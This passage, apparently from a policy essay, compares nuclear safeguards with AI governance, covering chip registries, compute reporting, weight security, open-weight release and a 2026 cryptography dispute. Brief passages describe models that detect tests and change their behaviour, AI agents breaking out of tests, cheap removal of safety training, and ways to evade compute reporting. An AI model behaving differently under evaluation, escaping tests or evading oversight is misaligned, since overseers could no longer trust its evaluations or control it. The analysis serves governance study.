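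The history of encryption suggests that software is hard to control. The US government long treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP published its code as a printed book, which people abroad could buy and scan. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Open-weight models spread just as easily, but the large ones need specialised chips to run, so governments have somewhat more ability to control their use.

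Scientists restrained their own work in genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions the next year, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded. The field was small and relied heavily on public money. AI companies compete for customers and raise private capital, so no funding agency could hold them to a pause.

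Critics of the nuclear model propose alternatives. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. The Food and Drug Administration can also keep a product off the market, so their proposal is more demanding than it sounds. Klyman and Piliero would restrict what states do with AI instead of who has it. They cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, which American officials later accused China of breaking. They also mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

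### A four-step test

Each of these measures worked or failed because of particular conditions, so a general verdict on whether AI is "like" nuclear technology isn't much use. It is better to take one measure at a time and go through four steps:

1. Establish what the measure achieved, compared with what would probably have happened without it.
2. Identify the condition it relied on. This may be physical, such as a scarce material, or political, such as two rivals wanting the same thing. Röhrlich notes that states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones.
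3. Check whether AI meets that condition. The answer may differ between closed and open-weight models, and it may change within a year.
4. If AI doesn't meet it, look for a substitute that could do the same job.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 can serve as an example because Hatz counts Cold War measures as part of nuclear history. American and Soviet warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and a collision could have started a war. The two navies agreed to keep their distance and to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Officers on both sides thought the agreement reduced the danger, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

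The agreement relied on two conditions: both navies feared an accidental war, and each could see what the other's ships were doing without inspectors. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting it so that states notify each other of dangerous AI incidents and of the start of large training runs. The United States and China may well both fear accidents, but it would be harder for each to see what the other is doing, especially with training runs. If an AI agent broke into another country's networks, the victim might notice, so a failure to report it could come to light. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

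Each government could instead require its own companies to report large training runs, and could then pass those reports to the other government. This would work only if the other government had some way to check them.

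## Tracking materials and inspecting sites: from uranium to computer chips

The IAEA has checked governments' reports on their uranium and plutonium for more than half a century. Its methods, and its failure to detect Iraq's bomb programme, are the best evidence on whether anyone could check similar reports about AI chips and training runs.

### Declarations, inspections and seals

Under the standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons, a government declares every site that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste stores. Each site's operator records what enters, leaves and stays in each part of the plant. The government also submits floor plans, which inspectors check during and after construction, because a hidden room could make the records worthless.

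*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors compare a state's accounts of its nuclear material with the material itself. They count and weigh containers, scan them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon, and also at random times. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium metal, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. Even monthly visits could therefore come too late to stop a state that already has plutonium metal.

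Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they sample. Suppose a store holds 400 containers, and someone would have to take a little from 20 of them to get enough for a bomb without leaving obvious gaps. If inspectors choose 43 containers at random, they have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that is short. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection with the most sensitive material. Inspectors also take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether someone has emptied a few completely.

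Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An intact seal means that nobody has opened the container, so the last measurement still holds. The seals are hard to copy, so a cheat can't break one and fit a replacement. In one year of the COVID-19 pandemic, the IAEA counted 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras and 2,975 inspections across some 1,350 sites. Its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

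### What a 1 percent error can hide

The inspectors' central sum is a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 580, then 20 kilograms are unaccounted for. The unaccounted amount should be zero for sealed items such as fuel rods, and any other result needs an explanation. It is almost never zero for liquids and powders, because every measurement is slightly off.

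The agency judges the result against its "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns that people often mistake these amounts for the minimum needed for a bomb. The amounts are rough planning figures, and some critics think a competent designer could build a bomb with half as much or less.

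At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent in the yearly balance. If the plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year, that is

0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kilograms,

or ten bombs' worth by the agency's own measure.

The 1 percent is a standard deviation, so even with no theft, the plant's measured balance would be off by more than 80 kilograms, in either direction, about one year in three. To avoid accusing an honest operator more than one year in twenty, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to 6 percent. A thief would have to take about 260 kilograms before the balance alone had a 95 percent chance of revealing it.

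Japan designed its Rokkasho plant on this scale. The plant was meant to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for an estimated 2,600 weapons, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). At about 3 kilograms per weapon, the hidden 80 kilograms would be enough for 26 bombs instead of ten. SRS Watch (2023), a campaign group, cites a lower figure of 6.6 tons from Japan's power companies and reports that the plant was by then 25 years behind schedule.

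Inspectors make up for the weakness of the balance by watching the process itself. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces how they learned to do this. At West Valley in New York, in 1969, inspectors mostly stood by and wrote down the readings while the operator took measurements. Later, at a small German plant in Karlsruhe, they discovered that the operator filtered samples before analysing them, so plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel never entered the accounts. They also recorded the charts from 25 tanks there, because an operator would have struggled to fake so many charts consistently. The paper's most practical lesson is that inspectors have to be involved while engineers are still designing a plant. Early on, operators didn't have to give the IAEA design information until six months before opening, which was too late to build in the right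 instruments.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

A material balance can't reveal a plant that inspectors don't know about. Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret programme that inspectors missed until after the Gulf War, even though part of it ran next to the declared buildings where they were checking material.

The inspectors were doing roughly what their agreements asked of them. Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators left this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries couldn't build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone, and doubted that governments would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Rafael Grossi, later head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". Inspections under the same kind of agreement also failed to reveal secret facilities that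 Iran, Libya and Syria built.

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement available since 1997. A government that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some conditions, they can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for unexplained particles of uranium or plutonium.

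Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that the protocol allows the agency to draw a "broader conclusion" about all of a country's nuclear material, including any hidden material. Reaching this conclusion takes time, and for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements in force. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. Before that, inspectors had used it to find particles of processed uranium at three undeclared Iranian sites. Other governments had told them about at least some of these sites. The agency depends on such tips because it has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites.

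As far as anyone knows, no government has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under these agreements. The most likely reason is that governments that wanted a bomb thought a secret plant was safer. The protocol was meant to close off that option, but it has rarely been tested, because Iran is almost the only country suspected of pursuing a weapon while applying the protocol.

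### Counting chips and reporting training runs

Developers can't train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for AI safeguards count chips instead of kilograms of uranium. In the version Baker sketches, every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and its owner reports where it is. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the data centre to show them those chips. Other inspectors watch the factories so that nobody can make unreported chips. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for this when they stationed teams of 30 outside a few of each other's missile plants to check what came out.

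Inspectors would sample chips as they sample containers of plutonium. Baker deliberately assumes a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips. If a violation needed 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to check about 58,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of finding one. That is fewer than the roughly 140,000 items Baker estimates IAEA inspectors examine each year. If the violation needed only 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 580,000 a year for the same chance.

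Developers would also report large training runs. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in California's law. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but spends only 40 percent of its capacity on useful work, sustains the same 4 × 10¹⁴ as the chips in the earlier training example. A run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

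If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the data centre is hard to hide because it uses about 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes.

Better algorithms make it easier by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that they cut this compute by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run |
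|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 290 |

After three years, a patient developer could do the job with fewer than 300 chips and about 0.4 megawatts, an amount of power that a single office building can use. Faster chips would reduce the number further. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would have to inspect more and more universities and ordinary businesses.

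Some governments have asked AI developers for reports, but they are less able to check them than the inspectors at West Valley, who could watch the instruments. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these rules rely on figures supplied by the companies, and that none of the governments has an independent technical way to verify them.

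### Which checks exist

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. Several have rough nuclear equivalents.

| Nuclear safeguard | Nearest AI equivalent | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' visits | Visits to data centres and chip factories | Available now |
| Environmental samples | Measurements of power and heat | Available now for finding large sites, but not for identifying AI training |
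| Declared stocks | A registry of chips | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Seals | Chip enclosures that reveal tampering | Needs research |
| Material balance | A meter on each chip, and records that let inspectors repeat parts of a training run | Needs research |

Current methods are mostly good at finding data centres but poor at showing what happens inside them. A power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only on cooperative systems. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

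It could be possible fairly soon to check where a chip is. A server would send the chip a coded request and time the response. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing could not respond to a server in Singapore that fast. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

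Meters on chips are much further off. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits count down an allowance of computation, and the chip stops working when the allowance runs out unless someone renews it. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's H100 chip, but no working prototype existed as of April 2026.

The closest thing to a material balance is a proposal to have chips save snapshots of a model's weights during training, along with a record of the training data. An inspector would pick two snapshots, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. To keep the weights secret, the inspector and the developer could run this test on a computer that both trust. Researchers haven't yet shown that such schemes are secure against a developer determined to cheat, or that they work for the largest training runs.

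Ansari recommends holding hardware checks to the standard that IAEA seals have to meet, which is that tampering leaves evidence. The checks don't have to be unbreakable, because a well-equipped state laboratory could probably cut into one chip and rewire it but couldn't do that to thousands. A flaw that a state secretly inserts at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

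The bigger problem is that these mechanisms may not be ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had begun in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the countries that now dominate chipmaking could lose much of their leverage by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view. After that, they could no longer insist that every advanced chip carry a meter.

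### Is verification feasible?

Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty is feasible with preparation. For each likely obstacle, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar or worse one.

AI companies will not want inspectors near their chips for fear of exposing secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while a soft cover hid the warheads' design. The cost of inspections looks manageable too. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, while the IAEA carries out nearly 3,000 inspections a year. There is no precedent for inspecting AI, but the IAEA had none either when it started with research reactors. It later expanded to all declared sites, and began looking for undeclared ones only after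 the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

Baker says that to prepare, governments would need secure, affordable hardware checks that don't expose trade secrets, and a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly. The nuclear record supports the second point well. The IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, but each country had to ratify the Additional Protocol separately, which took years longer and left many countries out. Negotiators who write an AI treaty around today's chips and thresholds would risk the same delays and gaps when the rules needed updating.

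Baker's case is weakest on its first point. The paper shows that verification would be feasible if somebody built the hardware, but three years later Ansari found that nobody had. Different nuclear agreements also overcame different obstacles, whereas an AI treaty might face all of them at once. Baker concedes that governments are probably less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons. Baker did the work mainly under contract to OpenAI's policy research team, and OpenAI proposed its own IAEA-style body a month after the paper appeared.

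### Smuggled chips and scattered training runs

Border detectors can pick up the radiation from plutonium, but chips give off no such signal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. In about eight months, the network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. A single buyer with all of them could have completed the run of 10²⁶ operations in about eighteen months. After three years of the algorithmic progress assumed above, the same chips could train a model to match it in three weeks.

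Export controls can still help. Ansari cites an assessment that smuggling is small compared with legal sales, and customs data can reveal suspicious routes. But an AI agency would face a problem like the one at Rokkasho, because an inspector who allows for a 1 percent error in a count of ten million chips could miss 100,000.

Developers might also spread a training run across many sites. Chips in a large cluster normally exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally, every 38 minutes in one case, so ordinary internet connections are enough. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, on several continents at once. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² operations,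 about 1,700 times fewer than the run in the example. Training across scattered sites was therefore far from the frontier in early 2026, and it is unclear whether it will catch up.

A simpler trick is to divide a run among several cloud companies. A run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could appear in their records as 58 unrelated jobs of 10²² each. To detect this, the companies would have to compare records, much as banks do to catch people who split up cash deposits.

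### Why a chip count doesn't measure ability

Even a perfect count of chips and training runs would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. One reason is that developers can use compute after training. They can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it try the same problem many times. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and software can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts works is

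1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

This matters for hacking, where the attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked. A limit on training compute would not cover any of this.

A developer can also train a model above the compute threshold, never release it, and use its answers to pass on some of its ability to a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Rules that cover only released models would not apply to the larger model, and the smaller one could fall outside rules based on training compute.

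The most worrying changes may need almost no compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A uranium plant has to do a lot of extra work to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, and inspectors have some chance of seeing it. They would have nothing comparable to see when someone fine-tunes a model on a laptop.

### Applying the four-step test to an "IAEA for AI"

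Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT. None of them built one as a member. Safeguards were only part of the reason, since bombing, American pressure and changes of government ended several programmes. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but it still built a bomb after announcing that it was leaving the treaty. Safeguards seem to make cheating slower and easier to detect, but stopping it is up to governments.

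They can do this because every nuclear bomb requires a material that is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. Its properties are also stable, so a kilogram of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is today.

AI meets this condition for the largest training runs, at least for now. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make fairly advanced chips, and only three companies made the most advanced ones. According to 2025 figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has about 15 percent, so an agreement between two governments would cover most of it. AI no longer meets the condition once training is over, because anyone with the weights can copy them. The same number of chips can also train a more capable model each year.

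The obvious substitute for weighing material is testing what models can do, which OpenAI's proposed agency would have done in addition to tracking compute. But Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight only works if overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that recent models undermine this because they can detect a test and change their behaviour. Full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. Nuclear inspectors don't face it, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not they are watching. An AI agency would need to combine tests with other evidence, such as staff interviews and records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, and it would still be less certain of its findings than the IAEA is about a sealed container.

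Part of the nuclear model could work for AI. Inspecting the largest data centres could give governments reasonable confidence that a rival isn't secretly running a frontier-scale training project. An inspectorate could start with site visits, power measurements and a chip registry while engineers work on the meters. It could not certify that a country has no dangerous AI, whereas the IAEA's broader conclusion comes close to certifying that a country has no nuclear weapons. Gomes, who favours a body with a role like the IAEA's, warns that tight restrictions without a supervised alternative would drive users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers, where inspectors would see even less.

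Proposals that also let the agency stop a training run or block a release would give it more power than the IAEA has. Chips that shut down unless their licence is renewed would make this technically possible, but they would also give whoever issues the licences power over every country that buys the chips. Ansari expects many governments to refuse unless several countries share control of the licensing.

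## Keeping dangerous knowledge, weapons and model weights from spreading

Inspectors can find a large data centre, but not every copy of a model that has left one. Governments and companies can also try to stop dangerous knowledge, weapons and model weights from getting out. Nuclear states have tried to keep others from getting their research and weapons, and have done much better with the weapons.

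### How nuclear secrets got out

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that fission might make a bomb possible, and asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish their measurements. The Paris team published anyway in April, reporting that each fission releases several neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

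Szilard had more success in 1940, when Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and therefore suits a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a worse result and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Secrecy may have helped steer them away from graphite, although cost also influenced their choice. Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts in 2015, found limited or ambiguous success at best.

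A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

The Manhattan Project told most of its workers only what they needed for their own jobs. Harry Truman got his first full briefing thirteen days after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and historians often estimate that spying had saved it a year or two.

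*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) applies this history to the idea of leaving AI safety research until powerful AI is close. According to Hatz, Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did then. Rival teams would be close behind, so the leading team would have very little time for safety work.

With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made information about how to design nuclear weapons "born secret," meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. The act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

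People worked out the designs despite the rule. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

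Robert Oppenheimer did not expect secrecy to hold, and the American plan of March 1946 for international control reflected his view. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says the plan's drafters concentrated on uranium because without it "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb".

Secrecy also harmed the governments that imposed it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) count excessive secrecy among the reasons that support for the failed Baruch Plan eroded. In Hatz's summary, they argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

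### Guarding the weapons

The US military calls its standard for nuclear weapons "surety". As War on the Rocks explains, this means the weapons are safe, secure and under positive control, so nobody can steal them or launch them inadvertently. Troops guard the storage sites, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and many weapons have locks that stop them from working without the right code.

The system has had embarrassing failures. In August 2007, an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. But there is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a complete nuclear weapon.

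Gibbons argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons. But Gibbons doubts that this is possible while companies depend on spreading their models widely.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that keeps its model closed could in principle guard the weights almost like warheads. That would make theft harder, but it would do little about customers who misuse the model through an ordinary account, or about AI agents that break out of a test.

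Weights are also harder to guard than warheads. A warhead can sit in a bunker for years, but a company has to load its weights onto thousands of chips, often in several data centres, and connect them to the internet so that customers can use the model.

### Stealing a model

RAND has a five-level scale for how well AI companies protect their model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which retells a *Financial Times* report, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below.

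Anthropic largely agrees with this assessment. In August it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against advanced state hackers and sophisticated insiders, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). At least one theft of other material has been reported. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, researchers working on a 2025 study learned that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top American company's AI data centre.

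One useful defence is to limit how much data can leave the building, which Anthropic began doing in 2025. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens of answers a second, at four bytes each, and a thief can hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic. Copying a two-terabyte model would take

(2 × 10¹²) ÷ (0.01 × 4 × 10⁶) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months, by which time the model would be out of date. A limit like this doesn't stop an employee who walks out with a drive. Nor does it protect ideas, since a new training method may fit on a few pages and an employee can remember it, much as Fuchs remembered bomb designs.

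Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. It set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. Amodei estimates that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 percent of that lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the delay protects more of it than it uses up, on average, when it cuts the chance of theft by more than 12 percentage points for a 12-month lead or 23 for a 6-month lead.

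In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the government should treat AI laboratories as strategic national assets, but warns that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a requirement makes economic sense. A company loses money if someone steals its model, but much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so it will probably spend too little on security if left to decide for itself.

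### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also release a model first to users they trust. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the project grew from a handful of large technology companies to about 200 organisations.

The US government now takes part in decisions about releasing AI models, but accounts differ on how much power it has. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, cites a CNBC report that the government blocked access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored it after weeks of negotiation. A White House official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies make their own release decisions. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

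The rules are secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. Semafor's columnist defends some secrecy because the reviews give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. That is a good reason to keep test results secret, but not the rules, because outsiders need to see the rules to tell whether the government applies them fairly.

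Staged release works only while the developer keeps the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that discovers its open-weight model is dangerous can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone switch. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs run compressed models on ordinary machines. For example, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 30 billion weights from 60 gigabytes to 15, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

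People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a developer that publishes weights has to anticipate what others might do with them years later.

The benefit of keeping a model closed depends on how soon an open-weight model can match it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber ability, while Britain's cyber centre puts it at four to six months.

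Gomes still makes a strong case for openness. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs in them. For much of the world, downloading a model is the most practical way to adapt AI to local needs without sending data to a foreign company. Keeping weights closed also doesn't fully protect a model's safety training. The cheap fine-tuning attack that removes it also worked on a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, although OpenAI can inspect the training examples submitted there and close the account.

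These are good reasons to release most models. They are weaker for the few most capable models, which need expensive servers that many of these users don't have. Developers could delay releasing those models' weights until defenders have had time to prepare. American rules alone couldn't ensure this delay, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The American review also exempts open-source models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026).

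### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A faster method would be dangerous knowledge that fits in a document, although using it might still take a lot of compute.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that would let only small, defined teams continue, in close coordination with the agency.

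On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they justified the testing as a way to give defenders more time.

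Secrecy caused trouble even before the statement. Anthropic had privately shown outside cryptographers some separate, theoretical papers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one man who had been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title, and others unscrambled it the next day. Critics complained that weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic. Mowshowitz replies that some of them wrongly took these harmless papers as proof that nothing more serious was going on.

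*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

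A case from July 2026 supports her. ITWeb reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that made its smallest version about 67 million times easier to break. HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme from the American standards process the day after Anthropic disclosed the flaw.

The history of secret mathematics is less clear. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but three academics in the United States published the same idea in 1977. In 1974 IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. These two secrets lasted 4 years and about 16 years. Such secrets will probably not last as long now, since two companies found weaknesses separately and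 other developers are only months behind.

American export controls on encryption in the 1990s worked badly. Companies could generally sell only weak encryption abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in eight days. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and remnants of the weak encryption still left many websites open to attack in 2015.

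The NSA's request has a better chance of working than those controls did. Back then, the government was trying to withhold a useful tool whose design was already public. In 2026, only a few people know the new methods, honest users don't need them, and they have to stay secret only until everyone has switched to new encryption. It is therefore reasonable to restrict the methods while telling everyone which systems to replace. A complete halt is harder to justify, because defenders would not learn which other systems are weak.

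### How long does secrecy need to last?

The four-step test gives different results for nuclear custody and nuclear secrecy. Custody has prevented the theft of complete weapons because there are fairly few of them, they rarely move and nobody can copy them. Closed weights meet these conditions only partly, and open weights don't meet them at all. Nuclear secrets leaked within a few years, but the leaks did limited damage because a design is useless without fissile material. Compute is a similar but weaker constraint in AI.

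The best substitute for lasting secrecy is to fix the weaknesses that the secret would let an attacker exploit. The table compares how long some of these fixes take with two estimates of the lead. Raschka's overall figure is three months, and the top of Epoch AI's range for cyber ability is seven months.

| Repair | Time needed | Is three months enough? | Is seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
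| Get 90 percent of users to install an update to popular software | Two weeks to three months | Just | Yes |
| Move OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems to post-quantum encryption | Up to about seven months | No | Just |
| Replace outdated equipment in power and water plants | Often years | No | No |

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, points out that cryptographers expect their systems to become obsolete and prepare replacements. That makes encryption one of the easier cases, but even there some damage is beyond repair, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. If messages must stay secret for *x* years, changing the encryption takes *y* years and attackers can break the old kind after *z* years, some messages are exposed whenever

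*x* + *y* > *z*.

If *x* is ten, *y* is one and *z* is five, a message sent just before the change will be readable for the last six years that it should have stayed secret.

Biological weapons are a much harder case because the human body can't be updated like software, and a vaccine against one germ may not work against the next. If a model gave real help with such weapons, its developer would have to keep the weights secret for far longer than the few months that rivals need to catch up, and those rivals would have to keep theirs secret too.

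## Treaties and bargains between states

Secrecy preserved the American monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years. Governments also tried to limit the weapons through three large bargains: international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, proposed in 1946; technical help for countries that agreed to use nuclear technology peacefully, from 1953; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. International ownership never happened, and people still argue about how much the two later bargains achieved.

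### The Baruch Plan

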